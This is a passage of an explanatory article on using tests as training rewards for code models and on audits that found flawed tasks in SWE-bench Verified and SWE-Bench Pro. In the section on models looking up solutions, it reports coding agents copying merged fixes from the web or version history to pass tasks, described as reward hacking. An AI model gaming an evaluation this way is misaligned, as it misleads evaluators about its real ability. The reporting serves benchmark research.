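2. A *generator* produces typical inputs, edge cases, and large or awkward inputs meant to catch slow programs.

The system discards inputs that the validator rejects and runs the known solution on the rest to get the outputs. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the two programs, this worked for 92.1% of problems.

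To measure quality, the team had models of different sizes write faulty solutions and counted how many each test suite caught. The new tests caught 95.6%, compared with 89.3% for TACO's original tests and 66.2% for tests made by the EvalPlus method. A reduced suite of about 20 tests per problem, chosen because they caught faulty solutions, still caught 94.7%. This last figure may be too high, because the same procedure produced the faulty solutions used to choose and score the tests. The measure also ignores false negatives, such as rejecting a correct program because its valid answer differs from the known solution's.

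The team then trained four seven-billion-parameter models on TACO's problems, once with the original tests and once with the reduced *Themis* suites. The new tests gave higher averages across three benchmarks every time, by 0.8 to 1.8 points. (One printed average, 56.7, doesn't match its own columns, which give 53.9. The range here uses the corrected figure.)

Another experiment used KodCode, a set of 447,000 machine-written problems with machine-written tests. When the model trained on 10,000 of these problems, chosen at random, the reward quickly climbed to nearly 1. GRPO gets no training signal from groups in which every program passes, so the model hardly changed, and its average score fell slightly, from 57.2% to 56.7%. Removing easy problems and those with few tests raised the score to 57.7%, and adding *Themis* tests raised it to 58.8%. Ye and colleagues attribute the first result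 to false positives, but easy problems would also push the reward to 1, and the filtering addressed both possible causes at once.

### Training the tester

Another approach is to train a model to write tests. The reward has to depend both on whether correct programs pass a test and on how many wrong programs the test rejects. Rewarding only the first encourages trivial tests, such as checking the median of [5], which almost all wrong programs would also pass.

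*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CURE, a method that trains one model to write both programs and tests. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and the system runs every program on the new tests and on the problem's existing tests. The existing tests determine which programs count as correct, and each program earns a point for each existing test it passes. A new test that accepts all the correct programs earns a point for each wrong program it rejects. A new test that rejects any correct program loses a point for each wrong program it accepts.

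CURE needs no reference solutions, but it does need good tests, in this case for 4,500 CodeContests problems. It produces a tester for problems that have no tests. On LiveBench, a general benchmark with a coding section, the share of the 14-billion-parameter model's tests that were correct rose from 27.8% to 73.3%. Across two model sizes and five benchmarks, test-writing improved by 37.8 points on average and single-attempt coding by 5.3. When a trained four-billion-parameter tester supplied the reward for a different model, the gains after 150 steps were comparable to those from the existing tests.

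*Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2026) introduces UTRL, which, by contrast, needs a reference solution for each problem but no tests. UTRL trains two separate models in turn, a tester and a coder. The tester writes a test suite, and UTRL discards as invalid any test that the reference solution fails. The tester's reward depends mainly on the share of the coder's programs that fail at least one valid test. A smaller part depends on how many of its tests were valid, with a minimum suite size so that a single easy test can't earn full marks. The coder then trains with the fraction of valid tests it passes as its reward.

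This is how different rewards worked for Qwen3-4B on 945 held-out TACO problems:

| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Imitating the reference solutions | 3.6% |
| Tests written by GPT-4o | Under 12% |
| UTRL | 15.3% |
| TACO's own tests | 15.9% |

UTRL came within about six problems of the human-written tests, but its tests were worse at picking the best of 32 programs. When Qwen3-8B wrote the programs, UTRL's tests led to a correct choice on 14.9% of problems, compared with 20.3% for TACO's tests. A suite can evidently be good enough to train on and still miss many errors in a large pool of programs.

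After one round of training the coder, the tester's reward for catching programs fell from 0.626 to 0.375, then rose to 0.447 with more training. Lee and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the coder's mistakes had become subtler. Part of the drop could also be due to the coder making fewer mistakes, since a valid test shouldn't catch a correct program. A third round brought no notable improvement.

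Training one model in several roles can also go wrong. Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, trained a three-billion-parameter model on MBPP problems with GRPO, and also trained it to compare its own programs and repair the failed ones. The pass rate on training problems rose to 69.6%, while the HumanEval score fell from 79.6% to 77.4%. With GRPO alone, the HumanEval score peaked at 81.6% and then fell back to its starting level. The study ran each method only once on a small model, and repair is a different task from writing tests, so the result doesn't contradict CURE. But it shows that gains on training problems in such a system may not carry over to new ones.

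### What wrong verdicts do to training

None of these suites is free of errors, so it matters how much error training can tolerate. Let q be the share of a model's programs that are correct. With the false-positive rate ρ⁺ and false-negative rate ρ⁻ from earlier, the share of passing programs that are correct is

$$\frac{q\,(1-\rho^-)}{q\,(1-\rho^-)+(1-q)\,\rho^+}$$

If the tests pass 95% of correct programs, this gives:

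| Correct before testing | Correct among passes, if 5% of wrong programs pass | If 1% of wrong programs pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 10% | 68% | 91% |
| 1% | 16% | 49% |

On hard problems, most programs that pass the tests are wrong, even when the tests seem accurate. If the tests accepted every correct program instead of 95% of them, the share of passing programs that are correct would rise only from 16% to 17%. Nearly all the possible improvement comes from rejecting more wrong programs.

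Training on passes that are 84% wrong sounds hopeless, but under a simple model it works. Suppose that errors are random: each time the tests judge a program, they pass it with probability 1 − ρ⁻ if it is correct and ρ⁺ if it isn't, whatever the program. The expected return is then

$$J=\rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,q \qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla J=(1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,\nabla q$$

A correct program earns a reward 95% of the time, and any given wrong program earns one 5% of the time. The average update points in the same direction as it would with perfect tests, but its length is multiplied by the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, here 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The update shrinks more with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, because false passes increase that deviation. When only 1% of the sampled programs are correct (q = 1%), the average GRPO update in a large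 group is 38% as long as it would be with perfect tests.

Real test suites don't make random errors. A wrong program that passes today will pass tomorrow, because it is the same program and the same tests. Expert iteration shows how much this matters. Starting from 1% correct programs and the same two error rates:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 1% | 16% | 79% | 99% |
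| The same errors every time | 1% | 16% | 16% | 16% |

When errors are random, each round is a new check, and wrong programs that passed earlier mostly fail the next one. Fixed errors let the same programs pass every time, so rounds after the first remove nothing. The policy gradient can produce an even worse result, as in the median example, where the wrong program displaced the correct one.

Training on many problems falls between these rows. If the tests for one problem miss a misspelled color and the tests for another miss a negative number, the model doesn't learn a consistent error from the two gaps. But if hundreds of suites never include an empty list, it learns to ignore that case. This difference may be why Zhang's small models did almost as well with MBPP's few tests as with the extended suite. It also makes the *AceCoder* filter's deletion of every test that contradicts one model's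 program more worrying than the filter's average error rate.

### Outvoting bad tests

If single tests are unreliable, a system can run many and keep the program that passes the most. CURE's theory covers this case. It assumes that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. Let p_u be the probability that a machine-written test is correct, and let p₀₁ and p₀₀ be the probabilities that a wrong program passes a correct test and a wrong test. The theory depends on

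$$\mu=p_u(1-p_{01})-(1-p_u)\,p_{00}$$

Multiplied out, this is again the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Wang and colleagues prove that if μ is positive, the probability that a correct program beats a wrong one approaches 1 as the number of tests m grows, with an error of at most roughly e^(−μ²m/8). If μ is zero or negative, adding tests doesn't bring that probability close to 1.

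The proof treats the tests as independent, and real ones aren't. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, trained a small test-writer called CodeRM-8B. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote the training tests, with known solutions to check them and deliberately weak solutions to weed out tests that accepted too much. These are the error rates on HumanEval+, where "one test" means one small set of cases:

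| Test-writer | Wrong programs accepted, one test | Correct programs rejected, one test | Wrong accepted, 100 tests | Correct rejected, 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 13.7% | 46.1% | 20.4% | 30.6% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 11.1% | 34.5% | 17.2% | 26.0% |
| CodeRM-8B | 11.2% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 22.7% |

A correct program passes a test written by CodeRM-8B about 61% of the time, and a wrong one passes about 11% of the time. Combining a hundred tests rejects 22.7% of correct programs and accepts more wrong ones than a single test does. If the tests erred independently and were equally good on every problem, a hundred of them would almost never misclassify a program, so many tests for the same problem evidently share the same mistake. CodeRM-8B is worse than the 70B model on single tests but better with a hundred, and Ma and colleagues suggest this is because its tests are more varied.

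Voting is still useful. Using CodeRM-8B's tests to choose among 100 programs raised Llama3-8B's score on HumanEval+ from 53.6% to 72.0%. On LiveCodeBench, where the right output is harder to work out, its score rose only from 12.0% to 15.2%. More tests helped most on problems the model rarely solved.

### The limits of sampling until something passes

Suppose a system samples programs until one passes the tests, then submits it. For a problem with q = 1%, the submission has a 16% chance of being correct (the share in the first table above), however many attempts the system makes. Extra attempts only make it more likely that the system submits something. If the tests were perfect, a weak model could match a strong one by trying often enough, but here its success rate cannot exceed 16%, so a model that gets 30% of its first attempts right is better on this problem.

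The best number of attempts can be surprisingly small. Take a set of problems, half with q = 50% and half with q = 1%, and tests that pass 95% of correct programs and 5% of wrong ones, at random:

| Attempts allowed | Correct submissions | Wrong submissions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 4% |
| 4 | 46% | 11% |
| 100 | 56% | 44% |

If the penalty for a wrong submission equals the reward for a correct one, four attempts is the best choice, and a hundred is worse than one. Pass@k has no penalty for wrong submissions, so more attempts always look better.

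Voting with many tests raises the ceiling, but larger pools of programs then need better tests. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, derive a bound for choosing among N programs with M independent test suites. To select a correct program with probability q′, the share p of tests with correct outputs has to satisfy

$$p\ \ge\ \frac{1+\sqrt{\frac{2}{M}\ln\!\left(\frac{1-q}{1-q'}\,N\right)}}{1+c}$$

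where c is the average share of a program's branches that the tests run. With q = 10%, q′ = 90%, c = 90% and 100 suites, the requirement is 68% for 10 programs and 75% for 1,000. With 20 suites it is 88% for 10 programs, and for 1,000 it exceeds 100%, so the bound can't guarantee anything. Ma and colleagues saw the practical effect in one of their pairings of coder and tester, where accuracy fell as the number of programs grew, as it did with some learned selectors.

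### Errors that do no harm

An error rate counts all mistakes equally, but a mistake affects training only through the programs the model writes. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze this for the policy gradient. In the simplest case, with a separate logit for each output, the logit changes at the rate π(a)(r(a) − J), as in the median example. Two kinds of error therefore have little effect. An output that gets too much reward, but still less than the current average J, generally loses probability anyway. And an output the model hardly ever writes has almost no influence, whatever reward it gets.

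Some errors even help. Suppose a model writes a brute-force program 20% of the time and a correct one 1% of the time, and spreads the other 79% thinly over many useless programs. The brute-force program passes 80% of the tests. With partial credit as the reward, the average is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.17, and the logits change at these rates:

| | Probability | Partial credit | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
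| Brute force | 0.20 | 0.20 × (0.80 − 0.17) = +0.126 | 0.20 × (0 − 0.01) = −0.002 |
| Correct | 0.01 | 0.01 × (1 − 0.17) = +0.008 | 0.01 × (1 − 0.01) = +0.010 |

With partial credit, the brute-force program's probability rises so quickly that the correct program's probability falls at first, even though the correct program earns the highest reward. Shang and colleagues prove that the resulting delay in learning the best output can be arbitrarily long if that output starts out rare enough. A reward that wrongly gives the mediocre output a score of zero avoids this delay. The result is consistent with the 2026 comparison of the two rewards, in which training got stuck on brute-force solutions.

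They tested the idea on instructions rather than code. Qwen3-1.7B had to satisfy two constraints at once (one example of a constraint is starting the response with a verb). When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start of training, rewarding each separately could lead it to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only full success could teach both. When the two were about equally hard, either reward tended to work. In some exceptions, rewarding each constraint separately taught both, and rewarding only full success failed.

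The theory suggests that test suites mainly need to reject the wrong programs that a model writes often. Rare wrong programs that pass the tests may still matter under GRPO, however. The proofs use the exact gradient of the expected reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, and gives its largest advantage to a program that is the only one in its group to pass.

### Replacing the tests with a learned score

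CodeScaler, the selector trained on pairs of passing and failing programs, can also supply the reward in training, so that nobody has to run the policy's programs. Learned rewards had usually done worse than tests. Zhu and colleagues report that theirs did better, even on the 24,000 verified problems used to train DeepCoder. These are average scores over four benchmarks, all graded by running tests:

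| Training problems | Reward | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-14B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder (verified tests) | Tests | 37.0% | 39.1% |
| | CodeScaler | 38.6% | 43.4% |
| KodCode (machine-written) | Tests | 33.5% | 37.7% |
| | CodeScaler | 35.3% | 39.4% |
| rStarCoder (machine-written) | Tests | 35.4% | 38.4% |
| | CodeScaler | 36.1% | 40.6% |

Zhu and colleagues argue that a model trained on test verdicts can provide a better training reward than the tests themselves because its scores are *dense*. When all the programs in a group fail, the tests give GRPO no signal, but a learned score still ranks them. Density alone can't explain the improvement, because other learned rewards are just as dense. On DeepCoder's problems with the 8B model, the reward model from *AceCoder* reached 33.2% and a general-purpose one 29.3%, both well below the tests.

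For the 14B model, the reward model's advantage over tests was 4.2 points with DeepCoder's verified tests and about 2 points with the two machine-written sets. This suggests that the advantage doesn't also come from correcting errors in the tests, which the reward model might do by giving a low score to a program that passes a weak suite but resembles programs that failed elsewhere. If it did, the advantage should be largest where the tests are weakest.

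The reward model also brings in information from outside the run. It learned from the programs and verdicts of an earlier training run on DeepCoder's problems, so a policy trained with it benefits from two runs' worth of testing. On KodCode and rStarCoder, the policy also benefits from DeepCoder's better tests. An experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests that the quality of those tests matters a great deal. The reward model that learned from DeepCoder's tests beat execution, but a second one, trained on verdicts from KodCode's weaker tests, mostly did not. The 8B model trained on rStarCoder with this second reward model scored 28.2% on CodeContests and 11.6% on Codeforces problems, compared with 29.4% and 13.2% when it was trained by running rStarCoder's tests. It was slightly ahead only on LiveCodeBench.

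Two precautions kept the training stable. A program that doesn't parse gets a reward of 0, and any other program's score z is converted to ln(1 + eᶻ), which is always positive, so a program that parses always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't. Adding these precautions to the general-purpose reward model improved its results too.

A learned score is useful in practice because it works on problems that have no tests. Zhu and colleagues generated 20,000 new problems without tests and added them to DeepCoder's 24,000. The 8B model's average rose from 38.6% to 39.6%, so the new problems contributed 1 point of the reported 14.6-point gain over the untrained model.

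Learned judges are weakest on programs that are nearly right. *Aletheia* trained models to pick the one correct program out of two to five without running them. The best model, with 14 billion parameters, chose correctly 88.0% of the time when the wrong programs passed at most half of the tests, but only 66.8% of the time when they passed 70% to 90%. Nearly right programs are likely to become more common as a policy improves, so a fixed judge used as the reward may become less reliable during training. Running a few good tests on a sample of the programs would reveal this.

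## 2023 to 2026: tests for changes to real software, and the audits that faulted them

Contest problems are short of tests, but developers of real software often write tests when they change their code. SWE-bench, a benchmark introduced in 2023, reuses such tests to grade language models on fixing reported problems in existing codebases, which is closer to a programmer's job than a contest is. But the developers wrote these tests after settling on a solution, so the tests may fail a model that sees only the original report and solves the problem in a different way.

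### How a resolved issue becomes a graded task

On GitHub, an *issue* is a report of a bug or a request for a feature. A *pull request* is a proposed change to the code, which the project's *maintainers* review and, if they accept it, merge into the main version. SWE-bench uses issues from 12 open-source Python projects that a merged pull request resolved. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the grading works:

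1. The benchmark restores the project to its state before the pull request.
2. It takes the tests that fail in this state and pass once the developers' fix is in place. These are the *fail-to-pass* tests.
3. It also takes *pass-to-pass* tests, which pass both before and after the fix.
4. The model receives the text of the issue and the old codebase, but not the tests, and edits the code.
5. The benchmark runs both groups of tests on the edited code and counts the issue as resolved only if all of them pass.

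Suppose a project's median function works for lists of odd length but not even length. After the fix, the test [4, 1, 3, 2] → 2.5 goes from failing to passing, while [3, 1, 2] → 2 passes both before and after. The first test checks the repair, and the second catches *regressions*, which are changes that break something that used to work.

### The 2024 filter

OpenAI suspected that some of the tasks were impossible. One concerned scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. According to the issue, a function ignored its `copy` argument. But the test required a deprecation warning with an exact wording, which the developers had chosen in a discussion the model couldn't see.

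OpenAI and the SWE-bench team had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks. Three developers reviewed each task and rated, from 0 to 3, how poorly the issue was specified and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 from any reviewer removed the task. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for their descriptions and 61.1% for their tests, and the filter removed 68.3% in all. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks.

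GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the filtered one. The filtered set has a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the filter removed many impossible tasks.

Reviewers mainly looked for false negatives, which are correct fixes that the tests reject. They did not rate whether the tests would accept a wrong fix, though they could mention it in a free-text field.

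### What OpenAI found in the remaining failures

By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The auditors found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these problems.

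This figure amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500, though people often repeat it as though it applied to the whole benchmark. The true share may be higher, because the audit left out 362 of the problems. Since o3 regularly passed those, their tests must accept at least one solution that a model is likely to write, but they may also accept wrong ones. The research organisation Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

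In 49 of the 82 flawed problems, the tests were too strict about how a solution was written. One of these problems came from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for diagrams of a program to include its type hints (notes in the code such as "this argument is a string"). The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. That name isn't in the issue, so a fix that produces the right diagrams but calls the function something else fails at the import, before the tests check any diagrams.

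In another 26 problems, the tests checked features that the description left out. One pull request in sympy, a mathematics library, resolved three issues with `nthroot_mod`, a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, a missing root at zero, while the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the missing root but failed the tests for the other two issues. The last seven problems had other flaws.

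### Solutions the models remembered

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, according to figures that R&D World (2026) collected from the developers' own documents. No model could score above 83.6% if the 82 flawed problems were impossible. Even if all of Mythos 5's failures were on flawed problems, it must have passed about 60 of them.

A model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test for something the description never mentions. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that a parameter of this name might have appeared "around 4.1 or 4.2", referring to Django versions.

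The auditors looked for more cases by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the identifier of a Django task, reproduced details of the description and the fix, including the exact pattern the developers used to validate usernames. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code that a fix had changed. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for another task after a short hint.

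These are selected examples, and OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model could recall. The models could also have learned the fixes from later versions of the projects, without seeing the benchmark. This makes little difference to the score, since a model that has memorized the fix has an advantage either way.

A more controlled experiment suggests that contamination can be hard to notice. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued training small models on 25 billion tokens of text. For some models, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the MBPP test problems and of a set of mathematics problems. These models' scores jumped, then fell back almost to those of the clean models. But after further training on separate, uncontaminated problems, whether by imitation or GRPO, the contaminated models again scored higher, typically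 by more than two percentage points. A check before this further training could therefore have missed the leak.

With GRPO, the contaminated models also did better on HumanEval, which had not leaked, so part of their advantage was real skill. The largest model had four billion parameters, and the error bars don't cover differences between training runs.

### The recommended replacement

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where the same questioning had turned up fewer and milder signs of contamination. The data company Scale AI built SWE-Bench Pro from larger changes, which often involve several files and could take a professional hours or days. It has a public set from 11 projects, a held-out set from 12 others, and a commercial set from 18 private codebases from startups. People added requirements and details of the expected interface to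 each task's description so models would not have to guess them.

GPT-5, the best model at launch, solved 23.3% of the tasks. Eight months later the best score on the public set was 80.3%, and OpenAI audited this benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Those 286 then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents inspected each project and ran its tests, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 tasks were broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

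Some faults were tiny. One task involved writing out the entries of a book's table of contents. The description specified the spacing exactly and gave examples with one space before a vertical bar, but the hidden tests required two, so a model that followed the instructions failed.

The added requirements had evidently not removed the mismatch between descriptions and tests. The auditors attribute it to the source of the tasks, because developers produce a pull request and its tests through a long conversation with each other and had no reason to design the tests as a fair exam.

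### How a score can exceed the share of sound tasks

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of them. It passed about 587 tasks, but the agents counted only 531 sound tasks and the engineers only 482. The model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'.

Some of the broken tasks are easier because their tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), and the agents did so in 30 (4.1%). Even if the model passed all of these and every sound task, it would still need at least 36 more passes by the engineers' count, or 26 by the agents'.

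The rest must come from tasks with the opposite fault, in which the tests reject many correct solutions but not all of them. A model may choose the name a test expects because similar code nearby follows the same convention. It is also more likely to pass if it remembers the original fix or can look it up while working. If a model passes 95% of the sound tasks and those make up 70% of the benchmark, it needs to pass only 46% of the broken ones to reach 80.3%.

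### Solutions the models looked up

A coding agent can browse the web and read the project's version history unless the testers prevent it. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it *solution contamination* when an agent solves a task with information it wasn't meant to have. This happens during the test, unlike ordinary contamination.

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports how often a model looked for existing fixes in tests by Cursor, the company behind a popular coding tool. Claude Opus 4.8 made 731 attempts on SWE-Bench Pro, and another AI agent read the records without knowing which attempts had passed. In 57% of the attempts, the model had found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the public web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it had searched the version history inside the test environment for the future fix. In 63% of the attempts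 that passed, the model had retrieved the fix.

Cursor then removed the history and blocked the web, except for software package downloads. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Cursor has a commercial reason to criticise public benchmarks because it promotes its own private one, CursorBench. But the result is more credible because Cursor's own model had the largest drop in the study.

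The 63% figure overstates how much Opus 4.8 depended on copying. Successes with a retrieved fix account for about 55 of its 87.1 points, but blocking access lowered the score by only 14. If blocking didn't affect the other attempts, the model still passed about three-quarters of the tasks on which it had copied the answer. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar check by Scale AI, in which an unnamed model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, or about two-thirds. Some of the remaining successes may have come from memory, which network restrictions can't block.

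### Comparing the auditors

Most of those who have audited SWE-Bench Pro stood to gain or lose from the result. When OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark, its GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6%, more than 20 points behind Anthropic's best model. The startup Datacurve published its audit in May 2026 together with a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. Scale AI has since repaired SWE-Bench Pro, and the company's reputation depends partly on people continuing to use the benchmark.

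Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each of the two benchmarks and ran ten model configurations three times on each task. A language model then judged whether each attempt had really solved the problem. According to VentureBeat, the tests in SWE-Bench Pro wrongly accepted 8.5% and wrongly rejected 24%, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. VentureBeat also gives a total error rate of 32% for SWE-Bench Pro, which makes sense only if both of its figures are shares of all the attempts reviewed. If 8.5% were the share of wrong solutions that passed and 24% the share of correct ones that failed, the total would lie between the two. If both are shares of all attempts, the false-negative rate ρ⁻ defined earlier is higher than 24%, because only some of the attempts were correct.

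Scale AI's repair covered all 731 tasks. AI agents compared the descriptions with the tests and examined failed attempts by strong models. Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours checking the problems that the agents had flagged. When a hidden test checked something the description left out, they usually added it to the description. They did not rewrite tests to match a description, and they removed most tasks whose tests were at fault. After an engineer had revised a description, another who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution had to solve it from the new text. Dan and colleagues list the main defect in each task that the team repaired or removed:

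| Defect | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| The grading setup or environment decides the result | 228 | 19 |
| The tests require something the description doesn't state | 119 | 22 |
| The tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| The description gives away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| The description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The total is 480 tasks, or 66% of the benchmark, compared with OpenAI's 30%. About half of the 480 had problems with the grading setup, such as a script that ran a whole project's tests when it needed only a few and ran out of memory. Without that row, 233 tasks remain, or 32%. The benchmark's maker and a critic whose models were behind on it therefore arrived at similar figures, though not necessarily for the same tasks.

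The three audits also suggest that the tests fail correct solutions more often than they pass wrong ones. This could partly reflect where the auditors looked, since a wrong solution that passes looks like any other success and gives them no failure to investigate. Datacurve's random sample avoids this problem, but a language model judged the solutions and may have missed subtle errors.

Both kinds of repair can change scores. One task was to list the applications installed on a Mac. The hidden test checked for the name "Sample", but the original description led models to report "Sample.app", and every configuration failed. After the description was changed to require names without ".app", all five systems in the comparison solved the task. Elsewhere, the old grading script could not apply its tests if the model had edited one of the same files, even when the edit was correct. This flaw had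 caused 44 attempts by two models to fail.

Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks with the web blocked. This is good evidence that nearly all of them can be solved as written, but weaker evidence of how often the model would fix a new issue, because the original fixes were public before it was trained. The auditors also used failures by Opus 5 and one other model to find faulty tasks, so they were more likely to notice a bad test that failed Opus 5 than one that failed only some other model.

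### Would the maintainers accept the code?

Even if the tests are perfect, a project may not want a change that passes them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They could accept a change or ask for revisions, as in their normal work.

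Maintainers also disagree with each other and with their own past decisions. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' scores from the maintainers were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than those from the tests. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests, while the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

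The adjustment is uncertain because it depends on only 47 human fixes. The true acceptance rate for such fixes could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points, substantial even at the low end.

Only some of these rejections mean that the tests were wrong. Some of the rejected changes didn't resolve the issue or broke other code, and those are false positives in the usual sense. Others worked but were verbose or didn't follow the project's conventions, and the tests were never meant to check for those problems. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many failures shifted from failing tests to poor code quality. The newer model passed more tests, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work.

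METR does not claim that the models cannot write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, while a human developer normally gets comments and revises. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and its successors may do better. There is some evidence that acceptance by maintainers is improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference largely disappears when METR includes only the best models of their time.

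The maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid change for only one issue. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that most of the problems o3 struggled with had unfair tests. However, the sample is small, and the three projects may have better tests than the other nine. The standards also differ, since OpenAI's engineers asked whether tests would reject a working solution, whereas a maintainer can reject one for its style.

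### Removing bad tasks from training

These faults also matter when such tasks supply a training reward. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen models train on tasks built automatically from pull requests. Before accepting a task, the system checks that its tests fail on the old code and pass on the developers' fix. This check rules out tests that don't work at all, but it would accept both the `get_annotation` and `nthroot_mod` tests.

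The team therefore built an AI judge that explores each project and checks whether the instructions are clear enough to work from and whether the tests match them. Some of the bad tasks it was meant to catch had instructions that were only a few words long or referred to private Slack discussions. One kind of bad test required the program to reproduce a typo.

On tasks that people had already labelled, the judge was better at assessing clarity than at assessing whether the tests matched the instructions. When given worked examples and the developers' fix, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 91 out of 100 for clarity and 81 for the match. The match is harder to assess because the judge has to work out from the code what the tests check.

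Tasks that a Qwen model never solved were much more likely to be broken than those it usually solved. The OpenAI audits found the same pattern in benchmarks. This pattern is a problem for any curriculum that treats a low pass rate as a sign of difficulty, because many of the tasks it ranks as hardest will simply be broken.

The team then trained a smaller model with and without the filter. Filtering improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from more accurate rewards and how much from no longer attempting unsolvable problems. The filter also can't stop a model from looking up the fix to a valid task, so the team used a separate monitor of the model's behaviour for that.

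### What laboratories report in late 2026

Developers have largely moved to newer benchmarks designed to avoid these faults. According to InfoQ (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 74.1% on DeepSWE v1.1 and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where an agent carries out tasks through a command line.

DeepSWE has 113 tasks from 91 open-source projects. Its makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so there is no merged pull request to remember or look up. According to Epoch AI, each task has a hand-written grading program, which accepts any implementation that behaves correctly. The agents have no internet access. The reference solutions average 668 added lines, compared with 120 in SWE-Bench Pro, although the task descriptions are less than half as long as SWE-Bench Pro's.

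The tasks are written by hand, which limits their number, and with only 113 of them, small differences in score mean little. Astra led OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by 1.4 points, or less than two tasks. The software company Vellum points out that Meta had reported 75.4% for one of its own models earlier the same week.

Cognition's FrontierCode addresses the problem that METR measured. Anthropic describes it as a test of whether models can solve difficult tasks while meeting the standards of high-quality production code. Cursor's private benchmark, CursorBench, imitates programmers' vague requests. In one task, the whole prompt is an error report followed by the word "fix", and in another the user blames the wrong part of the program. Claude Fable 5 scored 72.9% on CursorBench, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*.

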